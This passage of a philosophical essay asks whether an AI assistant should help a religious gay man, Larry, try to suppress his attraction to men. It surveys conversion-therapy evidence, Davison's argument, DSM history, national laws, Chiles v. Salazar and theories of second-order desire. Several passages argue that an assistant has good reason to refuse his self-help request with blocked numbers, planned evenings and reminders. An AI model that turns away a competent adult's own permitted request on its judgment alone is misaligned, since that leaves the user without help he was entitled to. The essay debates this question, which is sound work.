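Larry would very probably still be attracted to men after years of trying. Even among the 72 extremely religious men in Sullins's study, two thirds did not report the shift Larry wants. He might come away with something else, such as celibacy, a different label for his sexuality or friends in a support group. The effort could also take many years. Blosnich and colleagues note that, among the people Spitzer interviewed, those who had stopped had spent an average of 4.7 years trying, and those still trying had spent an average of 15.

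The blocked number, planned evenings and morning reminders Larry wants from an assistant are private methods of avoidance and self-control, much like the ones people rated worst in Dehlin and colleagues' study. Getting this help from an assistant may therefore not be safer than seeing a conversion therapist. People also started the private methods earlier and kept them up for longer, so the low ratings may partly reflect how many years they lost.

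The risks are harder to estimate than the chance of success. People who are trying to change are somewhat more depressed than similar people who are not, and many who have tried say that it hurt them. Nobody has established how much of the depression or suicidality the attempt causes. Some people are already suicidal when they start. About one in eight of Shidlo and Schroeder's participants had attempted suicide before therapy. Sullins counts 55 percent of the treated people in the national survey as having had suicidal thoughts before the year of their last treatment, though Blosnich and colleagues object that the survey can't show what came before their first treatment. So someone who makes Larry's request may already be in danger, whatever the attempt would do to him later.

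So an assistant has good reason not to help Larry in the way he asks, and this reason doesn't depend on where his wish came from. The reason would also no longer apply if someone invented a safe pill that worked.

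## Why do professions and laws not treat the person's own request as decisive?

Gerald Davison, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that therapists should refuse to change a client's sexual orientation even if they had a method that worked. He was concerned with where the request comes from and how granting it affects other people. Professional bodies and legislators have since drawn on both concerns and on the evidence about harm.

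### Davison's argument

Davison had treated gay men himself. McCrea (1976), in *Leaving the Gay Life Behind*, calls him the main architect of "playboy therapy", a kind of aversion conditioning in which a picture of a woman might appear as electric shocks stopped. At a conference in 1972, the psychologist Charles Silverstein attacked this kind of work. He described a boy who hears "faggot" in the playground, "sin" in church and "illness" at college, and then finds a counseling center that promises a cure. According to USC Dornsife, Davison was angry at first but came to think Silverstein had a point. In November 1974, in his presidential address to the main association of behavior therapists, he told members to stop trying to change anyone's sexual orientation.

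His argument ran roughly as follows.

1. Therapists are never neutral. By choosing which complaints to treat, they influence what their clients come to want.
2. Gay clients who ask to change have lived for years under pressure to want this, so nobody should treat the request as a free choice.
3. When therapists offer the treatment, they confirm the prejudice that led to the request, whether or not the treatment works. They also encourage more people to ask for it.
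4. Therapists have no general duty to do whatever a client asks.
5. So therapists should stop trying to change people's sexual orientation, even when clients ask them to.

Two critics objected that the treatments might work. Stony Brook University's *Ethics*, a page of abstracts, summarizes Davison's 1978 reply: his proposal rested on moral grounds, and arguments about whether therapists *can* change sexual preferences were beside the point. (He also thought that they couldn't, having looked through the published cases and found no cures.)

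Davison (2020), in *The Ethics and Politics of Sexual Reorientation Therapy*, illustrates the point about prejudice with an invented press release. In it, a governor who has just banned discrimination against Protestants sets aside $20 million for research into why people become Protestants and for services that help them convert to Catholicism or Judaism. The therapists will treat only Protestants who say they want to change. The program is insulting even though it is voluntary, and it would be just as insulting if every conversion succeeded.

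The claims about pressure and about prejudice support different conclusions. If pressure on clients were the only problem, a therapist could relieve it first and then do as the client asks. Silverstein proposed in 1972 that therapists help clients get over their guilt and shame, and "after that, let them choose". Davison's flat refusal depends on the idea that offering the treatment does damage in itself, even if the client feels no shame.

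But this means turning one client away for the sake of other gay people, which bothered Davison's colleagues. McCrea describes a panel in San Francisco in December 1975 at which a man in the audience asked, to loud applause, whether Davison was robbing clients of the dignity of deciding for themselves. The man also asked why anybody should have to live in pain because of what was going on around him. Davison answered that fewer clients at his clinic were asking to change than five years earlier, which he attributed partly to the gay rights movement, and that he expected the requests to keep falling. He may have been right, but that didn't help someone who was asking now. Silverstein answered that the treatment would leave such a person in more pain, which is an argument about outcomes and doesn't answer the question about dignity.

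Another therapist pointed out that society also pushes people to achieve, and asked whether Davison would question a weak student's wish to become a good one. Davison said that how far he went along with it would reflect his own bias, and that this was exactly his point. His answer is honest, but it concedes part of the argument. Other people's opinions shape nearly every wish, including Mimi's wish to stop taking heroin, so a therapist can't decide which requests to refuse by looking at pressure alone. Davison could decide only because he had already concluded that there was nothing wrong with being gay.

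David Begelman, who was on the same panel, defended the narrower claim that a client's wish can't be the only criterion. If it were, a therapist would have no grounds for refusing a client who wanted a lobotomy. This shows that some requests are out of bounds, but the case isn't much like Larry's. When Silverstein took up the comparison, someone called out to ask whether he was saying that being straight was like being a vegetable. Begelman's better example was a woman of Carl Jung's time who wanted to do graduate work in mathematics and had become convinced that this showed "pathological masculine tendencies". There was nothing wrong with her desire, but she had learned from the people around her to think there was. Begelman saw no reason to treat her for it.

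Davison's worry about confirming prejudice is probably more pressing for an AI company than for a therapist. A therapist can make an exception for one client, but an assistant that helps Larry will help anyone else who asks in the same way. The company is therefore in effect deciding whether to offer the treatment to the public.

### A diagnosis that depended on the patient's wish

Psychiatrists meanwhile tried letting the patient's own attitude decide. In December 1973 the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders, the DSM. Robert Spitzer, who thirty years later published the study he came to regret, had argued that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or makes it hard for people to function. Many gay people were happy and functioned well, so homosexuality in itself did not qualify. For gay people who were distressed,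 the association created a new category, "sexual orientation disturbance", which covered anyone who was bothered by their attraction to their own sex or wanted to change it.

In the third edition of the manual, DSM-III (1980), this diagnosis became *ego-dystonic homosexuality*. "Ego-dystonic" is a clinical term for a thought or desire that a person experiences as foreign, so it means much the same as disavowed. To meet the criteria, a patient had to complain that weak or absent heterosexual arousal was interfering with heterosexual relationships he or she wanted, and had to state that homosexual arousal was unwanted and a persistent source of distress.

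By these criteria Larry had a mental disorder, and a gay man who liked his life did not, even if both were attracted to men in the same way. Psychiatrists had written a form of deference into the diagnosis, because the patient's second-order desire determined whether the attraction was a symptom. But they applied it in only one direction, since a straight man who wished he were gay had no matching disorder. Begelman had already noticed this asymmetry in 1975, when he remarked that heterosexuals might have problems such as impotence but nobody ever diagnosed them with heterosexuality.

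The diagnosis lasted seven years. In the 1987 revision of the manual, the editors explained that it had suggested to some people that homosexuality itself was a disorder. They added that clinicians rarely used it and that few researchers had written about it. They also noted that almost all gay people in the United States first go through a phase in which their homosexuality is ego-dystonic.

This last reason is the hardest to reconcile with deference. If most gay people go through a phase of wishing they were straight, anyone who acts on that wish will often be acting on one the person would have given up. But the editors gave no figures, and the phase can be long, as it was for many of the Latter-day Saints in Lefevor and colleagues' study.

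A smaller form of the idea also lasted until DSM-5 came out in 2013. Until then, psychiatrists could diagnose persistent and marked distress about one's sexual orientation as a "sexual disorder not otherwise specified". That wording did not mention homosexuality, so in principle a heterosexual person could qualify. Davison regards all the versions between 1973 and 2013 as basically the same.

The World Health Organization kept its own version for longer. The tenth edition of its International Classification of Diseases, approved in 1990, included "egodystonic sexual orientation", a category for people who were sure of their orientation but wished it were different, and who might seek treatment to change it. Homosexuality itself was not a disorder in this edition. California Board of Psychology's *SB 1172 (Lieu)* (2012) quotes the organization as attributing such problems to society's intolerant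 attitudes or to a conflict between sexual urges and religious beliefs. A doctor could therefore accept that other people's intolerance had caused the problem and still diagnose the patient with a disorder.

The eleventh edition, which member states adopted in 2019 and which took effect in 2022, has no such category. The working group that recommended removing it, which included Susan Cochran and Jack Drescher, argued in the organization's *Bulletin* in 2014 that the category did not help doctors choose a treatment and that no treatment for it had good evidence. It added that doctors could diagnose depression or anxiety in gay patients as they would in anyone else, and that a special label might delay that diagnosis. A doctor who hears a wish like Larry's can still take it seriously as a sign of distress, but the wish no longer makes his attraction part of an illness.

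### The professions now, and the case for client choice

In 2009 the American Psychological Association adopted a resolution on attempts to change sexual orientation, based mainly on the lack of good evidence that they work. In February 2021 it opposed such attempts outright, on the grounds that same-sex attraction is a normal part of human variation that needs no treatment, and that trying to change it puts people at significant risk of harm. Lesley's *The Invisible Child* quotes a 2017 resolution in which the American Counseling Association also called the practice harmful and asked for a legal ban.

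In a 2017 memorandum, British health bodies defined conversion therapy as any approach that assumes one sexual orientation is inherently preferable to another and tries to bring about change on that basis (quoted in Trispiotis and Purshouse, 2021, *'Conversion Therapy' As Degrading Treatment*). A client's consent can't change whether an approach meets this definition, because the definition is about what the therapist assumes.

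Professionals often decline requests. An adult patient can refuse almost any treatment but has no matching right to demand whatever treatment they like. A surgeon who won't amputate a healthy arm is not forcing anything on the person who asked, and a therapist who says no to Larry likewise leaves him free to look elsewhere or to try on his own.

In 2002, when some psychologists wanted their profession to ban conversion therapy, their colleagues Mark Yarhouse and Warren Throckmorton made a well-known case for client choice. Psychologists commit to respecting their clients' self-determination and religious differences. Yarhouse and Throckmorton argued that a ban would replace the client's view of sexuality with the profession's, when an adult who knows the odds and the risks can decide for himself. Nicholas Cummings, a former president of the American Psychological Association, complained that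 calling all such therapy unethical gives outsiders a veto over patients' own goals. Cummings had himself helped lead the association to declare in 1975 that homosexuality was not a mental disorder.

Christian Research Institute's *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* cites Cummings's dissent and a 2009 survey of British practitioners. In the survey, 222 respondents (17 percent) had helped at least one client who wanted to reduce or change same-sex attraction, and 159 of them thought such help should be available. But only 4 percent of the whole sample said they would try to change a client's orientation if asked, so most of the 222 either would not do it again or did not see their work as changing anyone's orientation.

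The American Psychological Association's task force rejected the argument from self-determination in its 2009 report. It argued that giving clients the treatment they request does not necessarily increase their self-determination, and that a therapist who simply hands over a treatment with poor prospects has given up the job of working out what would help. This is a good reply to a therapist who asks no questions, but a weaker one to a therapist who explains the evidence carefully and whose client still wants to go ahead. Patients with advanced cancer accept low odds and serious side effects, and a man who believes that his salvation is at stake might accept odds of one in twenty-five. Davison would say that the cancer patient has a disease and the gay man does not, but the religious client may well agree that he isn't ill and still want to change.

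The legal scholars Trispiotis and Purshouse offer a reply that does not depend on the odds. They argue that all forms of conversion therapy treat gay people as having less moral worth than others, and that a practice can degrade someone who doesn't see it that way. On their account, even talk therapy that nobody forces on the client is degrading treatment under the European Convention on Human Rights, so consent might not be enough. But a devout man who has thought about his choice for years may find this argument more disrespectful than the therapy.

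Yarhouse and Throckmorton themselves moved away from change as a goal. Their 2006 guidelines aim to help clients live by their own values, religious or otherwise, without trying to change whom they are attracted to. Much of the case for client choice still holds under this approach. Larry can still decide whether to date men, stay single or remain in his church, and a therapist can respect those decisions while declining to try to make him straight.

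### What the law does with an adult's consent

Legislators have had to decide whether an adult's consent makes conversion therapy lawful, and they have come to different answers.

Germany's 2020 law bans conversion therapy for anyone under 18. Providing it to an adult is a crime only if the adult's consent results from a defect of will, which Trispiotis and Purshouse summarize as coercion, deceit or misapprehension. An adult who freely asks for it and understands it may have it, although nobody may advertise it publicly. The test covers how the client came to agree to the treatment, but probably not how he came to want to be straight. If so, Larry's consent would be valid despite his upbringing, but a therapist's false promise of success might invalidate it.

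Canada's government first proposed to protect adults only from conversion therapy performed against their will. That bill lapsed when an election was called in 2021, and the one Parliament passed that December has no such limit. Anyone who knowingly causes another person to undergo conversion therapy faces up to five years in prison, even if that person wanted it. The preamble gives a reason much like Davison's, that the practice harms society as well as the client because it spreads the myth that heterosexuality is preferable to other orientations. People who try to change themselves do not commit the crime, because it requires a second person.

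New Zealand's 2022 law makes it a crime to perform a conversion practice on anyone who is under 18 or who lacks the capacity to make decisions about their own health or welfare. With other adults, it is a crime only if the practice causes serious harm and the practitioner knew it would or recklessly ignored the risk. Consent is not a defense to either charge. People can also bring a civil complaint without having to prove serious harm.

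Few American states have restricted conversion therapy for adults. Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) reports a count by the researchers Monideepa Becerra and Glenn Turner of the laws in force before the Supreme Court ruled on the subject in March 2026. Of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 30 had a law about conversion therapy, though two of the 30 explicitly allowed it. Twenty-five of the laws covered only minors, two also covered adults under guardianship or with limited legal capacity, and three covered all ages. Most applied only to licensed professionals.

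Suppose Larry asked a licensed therapist for conversion therapy, and the therapist agreed.

| | Larry is 26 and knows the evidence | Larry is 26 and the therapist falsely told him it usually works | Larry is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Legal | Probably a crime | A crime |
| Canada | A crime | A crime | A crime |
| New Zealand | A crime only if there is serious harm | A crime only if there is serious harm | A crime |
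| Most U.S. states with a ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | The therapist could lose his license, but can now challenge the ban if he only talks |

In all of these places, the outcome for an adult does not depend on why he wants to change. A court would treat a man with Larry's history the same as one who had come to the same wish after years of study, if both had understood what they were agreeing to.

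### Chiles v. Salazar

*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court case that put the American bans in doubt, involved a counselor whose method, as she describes it, is close to deference. Kaley Chiles, who is licensed in Colorado, uses only talk therapy. She says she starts without goals of her own, asks clients about theirs, and helps them get there. Some clients, including some minors, are content with their orientation and want help with family or friends. Others want to reduce or eliminate unwanted attractions, and she is willing to help them too.

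A 2019 Colorado law stopped Chiles from helping minors with the latter goal. It barred licensed counselors from any attempt to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to reduce same-sex attraction. Penalties ranged from a fine to the loss of a license. Counselors could still offer acceptance and support while young clients explored their identity. Chiles sued, arguing that the law violated her freedom of speech. She did not object to the state's ban on physical methods such as electric shocks.

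On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that all Chiles does is speak, and that calling her speech a treatment does not turn it into conduct. The law also favored one viewpoint, since it let her support a gay client's orientation but not help the client try to change it. American courts are especially suspicious of such laws. The lower courts had asked only whether Colorado had a rational basis for the law. The Court held that they should have applied a much stricter test, and it sent the case back to them.

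The clients' wishes play a small part in this reasoning. Gorsuch mentions that the law kept Chiles from voicing certain views to "consenting clients". He also notes that it did not let clients agree to depart from the usual standard of care, as malpractice law sometimes does. But he protects the counselor's right to speak. *Doctors Can't Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* (2026), an opinion piece from Bloomberg Government, calls the ruling a victory for patients' rights too. Perhaps it is, since patients may now hear more views, but it does not entitle any patient to the therapy, and a counselor who thinks the therapy harmful can still refuse to provide it.

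The majority also did not find that conversion therapy works or is safe. Gorsuch called the question before the Court narrow and said that the best way to help such minors is a matter of fierce public debate. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, was also the only justice to go through the evidence at any length. She concluded that even talk therapy harms patients, first by telling them that their orientation is something to fix and then by giving them a goal they can't reach. She gave the example of Mathew Shurka, whose therapists decided that his mother was the cause of his orientation and told him to avoid speaking to her, and who had hardly any contact with her for three years. In Jackson's view, the state can hold licensed professionals to a standard of care, and a client's request does not release them from it.

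Gorsuch's best argument comes from the history of psychiatry. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. If states could silence any counselor who departs from the professional consensus, a state could then have punished counselors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Silverstein and Davison needed and used the freedom to contradict their own profession. This is a strong reason to keep the government from enforcing a consensus, but it gives a counselor, or a company that runs an AI assistant, much less reason to help with something they believe is harmful.

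### After the ruling

The Court did not strike down the other states' laws, or even all of Colorado's. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law regulating what counselors say without favoring one side would raise a harder question. Colorado's legislature seems to have had something like this in mind when it passed a new law, in force since July 1. The law targets attempts to steer a minor toward *any* predetermined sexual orientation or gender identity, according to Ex-Gay Watch. It still covers attempts to eliminate a minor's attraction to a particular sex. A counselor who pushed a confused teenager to accept that he was gay could presumably now be penalized too. California's governor signed an update to that state's law in September, Newsroom America reported.

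Michigan agreed in July to stop enforcing its ban on conversion therapy for minors (Pluta, 2026, *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban*). Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers said he would keep his state's rule, which Lamb (2026), in *Wisconsin Governor Will Defy Supreme Court 'Conversion Therapy' Ruling*, treats as open defiance of the Supreme Court. A federal appeals court revived two counselors' challenge to local bans in Kansas City and Jackson County, Missouri (Gryboski, 2026, *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*). A therapist's challenge to Washington State's ban was also revived in August.

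Nearly all of these disputes are about licensed professionals and clients under 18. During the argument in *Chiles*, Colorado's lawyer conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice that Chiles wanted to give. An AI assistant has no license either, so a law of this kind would presumably not have applied to it even before the ruling. Larry is 26, so in most states with a ban he could always have hired a licensed therapist to try to make him straight.

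## Why does a desire about a desire have no authority of its own?

Suppose a chemist invents a pill that makes a man attracted to women instead of men. It works every time, has no side effects and changes nothing else about him. If Larry asks for one, nobody can refuse him on the grounds that it will fail or make him ill. The only question left is whether his wish to be rid of his attraction to men is reason enough to help him.

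### The pill and other people

In 2014 Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu argued that a consenting adult could permissibly use such technology, under strict conditions. Their main example is a student at a yeshiva, a school where Orthodox Jews study religious texts, whose attraction to men gets in the way of his spiritual goals. Bradfield (2021), in *Sexual identity or religious freedom*, sets out their reasoning. The student suffers badly, and he can't or won't give up the religious norms that make him suffer. The norms may be unjust, but changing them will take a long time, and Earp and his colleagues don't think he should have to wait while he is in pain.

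Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, cites a report in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that ultra-Orthodox yeshiva students were getting psychiatric drugs to suppress their sexual feelings, at the request of rabbis and marriage counselors. Drugs like these can dull desire but can't redirect it, and in these cases the request came from someone other than the student.

Earp doesn't defend existing conversion therapy. *Born this way?* (Vierra and Earp, 2015) supported President Obama's call for a ban, which rested on the harm the therapy does to minors. That argument doesn't apply to a harmless pill, so anyone who objects to one needs a different argument.

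Delmas (2014), in *Three Harms of "Conversion" Therapy*, grants that the student might benefit but, like Davison, thinks the option itself would harm other gay people in a prejudiced society. Many people tolerate homosexuality because they believe nobody can control it. If there were a pill, relatives and clergy could press a gay man to take it, some out of prejudice and some out of concern for him. Even if nobody pressed him, he might have to explain why he hadn't taken it, since staying gay would now be a choice. Taking it would often be rational, because prejudice makes gay people's lives harder, but each person who took it would leave a smaller and more stigmatized group behind. Delmas concludes that nobody should create the technology.

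Aas and Delmas, in *The ethics of sexual reorientation*, call this a "clinical collective action problem", in which each treatment relieves one patient but helps worsen the conditions that make patients suffer. Doctors are badly placed to solve it because their job is to relieve the patient in front of them. Aas and Delmas think the medical profession would probably have to provide the technology if it existed, so they ask researchers not to develop it. They object to using it in an unjust society. Bradfield reports that in a just society they would accept it as an addition to people's freedom, which two straight friends of the same sex, for example, might use to become a couple.

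Bradfield would allow a safe treatment now, in rare cases of severe distress where nothing else helps. He points out that doctors who treat wounded soldiers enable them to return to battle, and that this doesn't make the doctors supporters of war. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because treating the wounded doesn't lower anyone's opinion of the other soldiers, whereas Delmas fears that each use of the pill would change how people see those who refuse it. Bradfield would also allow treatment for children too young to consent, whom Earp and his colleagues exclude. A young child may have no settled wish about his orientation, so the argument for treating him rests entirely on relieving suffering.

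Delmas weighs Larry's interests against other people's, and she could do so even if his wish did represent what he really wants. To leave other people out of it, suppose that only one pill exists and that nobody else will ever know he took it. Somebody who thinks his request now settles whether he should have the pill probably believes that his wish is a judgment and not just another urge, that it is wiser and more truly his own than the attraction is, and that he would be better off if it came true. Any of these might be true of a particular wish, but none follows from its being about another desire.

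### A higher desire is one more desire

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) makes the classic objection to Frankfurt. Frankfurt used second-order volitions to explain how the unwilling addict can side with one of her desires against another. But Watson pointed out that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. If Mimi wants heroin and also wants that desire not to win, she has one more desire in the conflict, and nothing yet shows why it deserves to prevail. She could even be a wanton about her second-order desires, if she had several and didn't care which of them won.

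Even if Larry cares about his desire to be rid of his attraction to Ted, in the sense that he wants to go on having it, that is a third-order desire, and we can ask what gives it authority too. A fourth-order desire would only postpone the answer. If the series never ends, nothing in it ever gets any authority. If it does end, the last desire has no higher desire behind it, so it has no more backing of this kind than a simple craving has.

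Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971, writing that only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" stops people from endlessly forming higher-order desires. He added that a person can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying *decisively* with one of his first-order desires. The commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson objected that if "decisive" only means that the person refuses to go any higher, then stopping there is arbitrary. If it means something more, he argued, then the commitment is what matters, and people can commit themselves to a course of action without having any desire about their desires.

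Watson's own account distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A person's values are the aims and principles he would describe, when calm and not deceiving himself, as making a life good and defensible. People can want things they don't value at all. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, although she sees nothing good in doing so.

On this account, a helper learns very little from knowing that a desire is second-order. People usually start by asking what is worth doing, and their second-order volitions follow from the answer. Larry started with a belief about conduct, that sex between men is wrong, and he wants to lose the attraction partly because of that belief. To judge whether his wish deserves support, a helper has to examine the belief.

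One of Watson's examples resembles Larry's case. A man thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and that merely having them shows how corrupt he is. Watson contrasts him with someone who chooses celibacy because he expects it to be the most fulfilling life for him. The second man sees some good in sex, so he counts giving it up as a loss, while the first thinks he is losing nothing.

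Watson uses this example only to show how much a man's values can differ from his desires, and leaves open whether the values are any good. If Larry sincerely believes what this man believes, then the attraction is wrong by his own values. A helper who served people's values instead of their second-order desires might still give Larry the pill.

### Wholehearted Larry

Frankfurt kept working on the problem, and in 1987 he compared a decisive commitment to finishing a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could check it forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once he is confident that he would keep getting the same result. Frankfurt thought a person can likewise stop questioning his desires once he is *wholehearted*, meaning no longer divided about which desire he sides with. An addict can be wholehearted about quitting while she still craves the drug, as long as she has no mixed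 feelings about which desire should win.

In 1992 he added an account of being *satisfied* with one's desires. On this account, satisfaction requires no further desire or decision, only the absence of a restless urge to change one's condition. Because an absence doesn't need a still higher desire to approve of it, the regress never starts.

This improves on Frankfurt's 1971 reply, but it works badly for Larry. Suppose first that he is torn. He wants the pill, but he is also happy whenever he hears Ted's car pull in, and he keeps putting off asking for it. Then he isn't wholehearted, so on Frankfurt's account his wish doesn't yet represent him. That seems right for Larry, but many addicts are torn too. Mimi may delete her dealer's number on Monday and regret it on Tuesday, and few people would think this makes her wish to quit less worth helping.

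Suppose that Larry isn't torn at all. He has never knowingly met a gay man, has never doubted what he learned as a boy, and feels no urge to reconsider. He is wholehearted because his upbringing was so thorough. If this gives his wish authority, then parents and preachers can increase that authority by closing off the alternatives more completely. Frankfurt was willing to accept this kind of consequence. He held that it matters whether a person identifies with a desire, but not how he came to do so.

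The comparison with sums also fails here. Someone who rechecks a sum can discover a mistake, because the right answer doesn't depend on what he already thinks. But if Larry checks his wish only against the beliefs that produced it, he will get the same answer every time, even if those beliefs are false.

### Where the wish came from

In *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986), the philosopher Marilyn Friedman argued that upbringing can instill second-order desires as easily as first-order ones, so people don't necessarily produce the former themselves any more than the latter. A woman who learned as a girl that a good wife stays at home might long for a job and wish she didn't. Her longing may well be a better sign of what she cares about than her wish to be rid of it.

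Watson had noticed something similar. A man may be reluctant to divorce only because he grew up thinking it wicked, although he no longer sees any reason to stay married. He will probably describe his reluctance in moral language and feel guilty if he leaves, so he can easily mistake it for one of his values. But the reluctance is as independent of his judgment as hunger is. Part of Larry's wish may be like this. If he came to think there was nothing wrong with gay men and still recoiled from them, his recoil would not be one of his values.

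This argument has the same limit as Davison's point about pressure, because other people shape nearly every wish. Copp points out in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that without a family and a culture we might have had no values at all, and so nothing to govern our lives by. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of autonomy have also tried to show that social influence and self-determination are compatible.

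A desire doesn't gain authority just because nobody instilled it. Presumably nobody taught the mother in Watson's example to want to drown her baby. Friedman's point removes a presumption in favor of the second-order desire without creating one in favor of the first-order desire. Some philosophers have therefore added conditions about how a wish must have come about, or what it must be for, before it has authority.

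Gerald Dworkin once held that autonomous people identify with their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he dropped this requirement and came to think that autonomy involves the capacity to ask whether one identifies with them. By that standard, Larry could be autonomous whether he rejected his attraction or embraced it, provided he was really able to ask whether he identified with it. The wholehearted Larry, who has never considered that the answer might be different, may lack that capacity.

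Autonomy is also supposed to protect people from paternalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. If Larry had the pill in his hand, respect for his autonomy would be a good reason not to take it away. But it would be an equally good reason not to lock him in if he set off for Ted's house while wishing he didn't want to go. This kind of respect protects what he decides to do, whichever desire he acts on.

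### Huckleberry Finn

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses a well-known case against the view that a considered judgment is a better guide than a mere feeling, even when other people instilled the judgment. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, who has done him no harm. Huck grew up in rural Missouri among people who regarded slaves as property, and he has never questioned this.

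Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Then two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't, and says "He's white." He believes he has done wrong because he was too weak to turn Jim in.

Bennett observes that Huck can give reasons for turning Jim in but none for protecting him, only a feeling for his friend. Yet that feeling leads him to do the right thing, while acting on his reasons would have been terrible. Huck presumably wants his sympathy not to move him. An assistant that followed the rule of deference would therefore have to help him overcome it and paddle to shore to turn Jim in.

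Philosophers disagree about whether Twain's Huck is as blind to the moral case for helping Jim as Bennett says, but the argument works for anyone who fits Bennett's description. Bennett also discusses Heinrich Himmler, whose principles overrode his sympathy. Himmler, who was in charge of the Nazi concentration camps, praised his officers for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". He thought it nobler to feel sympathy and override it than to feel nothing.

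Bennett recommends that people use their sympathies to check their principles. The poet Wilfred Owen went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but after what he saw there, he could no longer believe that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett doesn't conclude that people should simply follow their feelings, and he refuses to give his own sympathies "a blank cheque in advance". A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor, for example, may be wrong to give in to her pity.

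Unlike Huck's sympathy for Jim, Larry's desire to sleep with a neighbor isn't concern for another person. This matters because attraction alone doesn't count against a doctrine about sex in the way that sympathy for Jim counts against slavery. But what Larry feels for Ted may include tenderness and pleasure in his company, which are hard to reconcile with his belief that love between men is gross. If he took the pill now, he would lose some of the feelings that might lead him to revise that belief. Like Larry's pill, one that removed Huck's sympathy for Jim would have had no side effects, but Huck would have gone on thinking that slavery was right.

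### The whole self

Cases like Huck's also bear on who a person is. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment *akrasia*. In *inverse akrasia*, the act is better than the judgment, and other people admire the person for it. This is awkward for anyone who identifies the real self with reflection or higher-order volitions, because they would have to say that Huck's admirable act didn't come from his real self.

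Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) conclude in *Praise, blame and the whole self* that no single part of the mind has this privileged position. On their view, an act expresses a person to the degree that the motives behind it are integrated into the person's whole personality. A motive, whether a principle or an appetite, is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. According to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, the thought behind such views is that a person's motives can reveal what they truly care about better than their misguided judgments do.

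This fits Mimi well. Her craving is powerful, but it conflicts with nearly everything else she cares about, such as her friends, her health and her job, while her wish to quit fits with all of them. That is a good reason to side with the wish, and it doesn't depend on the wish being second-order.

Larry's case is harder. His attraction to men affects whom he notices, whom he misses and what sort of home he daydreams about. Many people regard sexual orientations as deep features of who someone is and other sexual preferences as trivial by comparison, and *Sexual Orientations, Sexual Preferences, and Well-Being* defends an account that connects this difference to well-being. But Larry's faith and his love for his parents are deep as well, and the conflict between them and the attraction is mutual. If his friends, job and hopes of marriage were all tied to his church, the wish to be straight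 might even be better integrated than the attraction. Besides, Arpaly and Schroeder were writing about praise and blame, so using their view to decide what to help someone with requires a further step.

### Wanting to lose the disgust

Marcus grew up in the same church as Larry. He is also attracted to men, and he feels the same disgust when he notices it. But he wants to lose the disgust, not the attraction. His second-order desire is as strong as Larry's, so anyone who defers to them both will help Larry get rid of his attraction and Marcus get rid of his disgust.

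Upbringing can produce first-order reactions as well as second-order desires, and Marcus's disgust is a first-order reaction even if other people taught it to him. Both men have an attraction and an aversion that conflict, but Larry's second-order desire supports the aversion while Marcus's supports the attraction. Reversing the rule of deference and always siding with first-order desires therefore wouldn't help, because a helper who did that would protect Marcus's disgust against his own wish to lose it. Deference also gives no answer if Larry wants to lose both the attraction and the disgust.

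A chemist who can redirect a man's attraction could presumably also make a pill that removes the disgust and leaves the attraction alone. Watson notes that when an unsatisfied desire makes someone suffer, the suffering gives him a reason to end the desire, whether by satisfying it or with tranquilizers or cold showers. Similarly, if Larry's misery comes from the clash between attraction and disgust, either pill would end it.

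This weakens Earp and his colleagues' argument from suffering. Their student is unable or unwilling to abandon the norms that cause his distress. If he wants to stop feeling disgusted but can't, the new pill would help him, and he could keep his attraction. If he is unwilling, he will turn it down because he thinks disgust is the correct response. But then the case for changing his orientation rests partly on his belief that the attraction is wrong, and not only on his pain.

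### What would be good for Larry

A helper could ask what would make Larry's life go better, instead of trying to decide which of his desires represents him. The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. Some philosophers who accept it count only certain desires, such as second-order or autonomous ones. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, counts all desires alike, whether first-order or second-order, autonomous or not. He also counts the desires people actually have, not the ones they would have if better informed.

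Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting. In one, people want whatever they voluntarily try to get. In the other, which he calls genuine attraction, they want only what appeals to them. He thinks only genuine attraction matters to well-being. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Justin Gosling, a man longs to go for a walk but goes, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance. The man wanted the visit more in the first sense, because he chose it, but only the walk appealed to him.

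He also describes a smoker who spends a month resisting constant cravings. The smoker gets what he chose at every moment but still has a bad month, because the cigarettes he refused appealed to him more. If he died of something unrelated at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking. Quitting is normally good for him because of the years that follow. The same reasoning supports helping Mimi, without giving special weight to her second-order desire.

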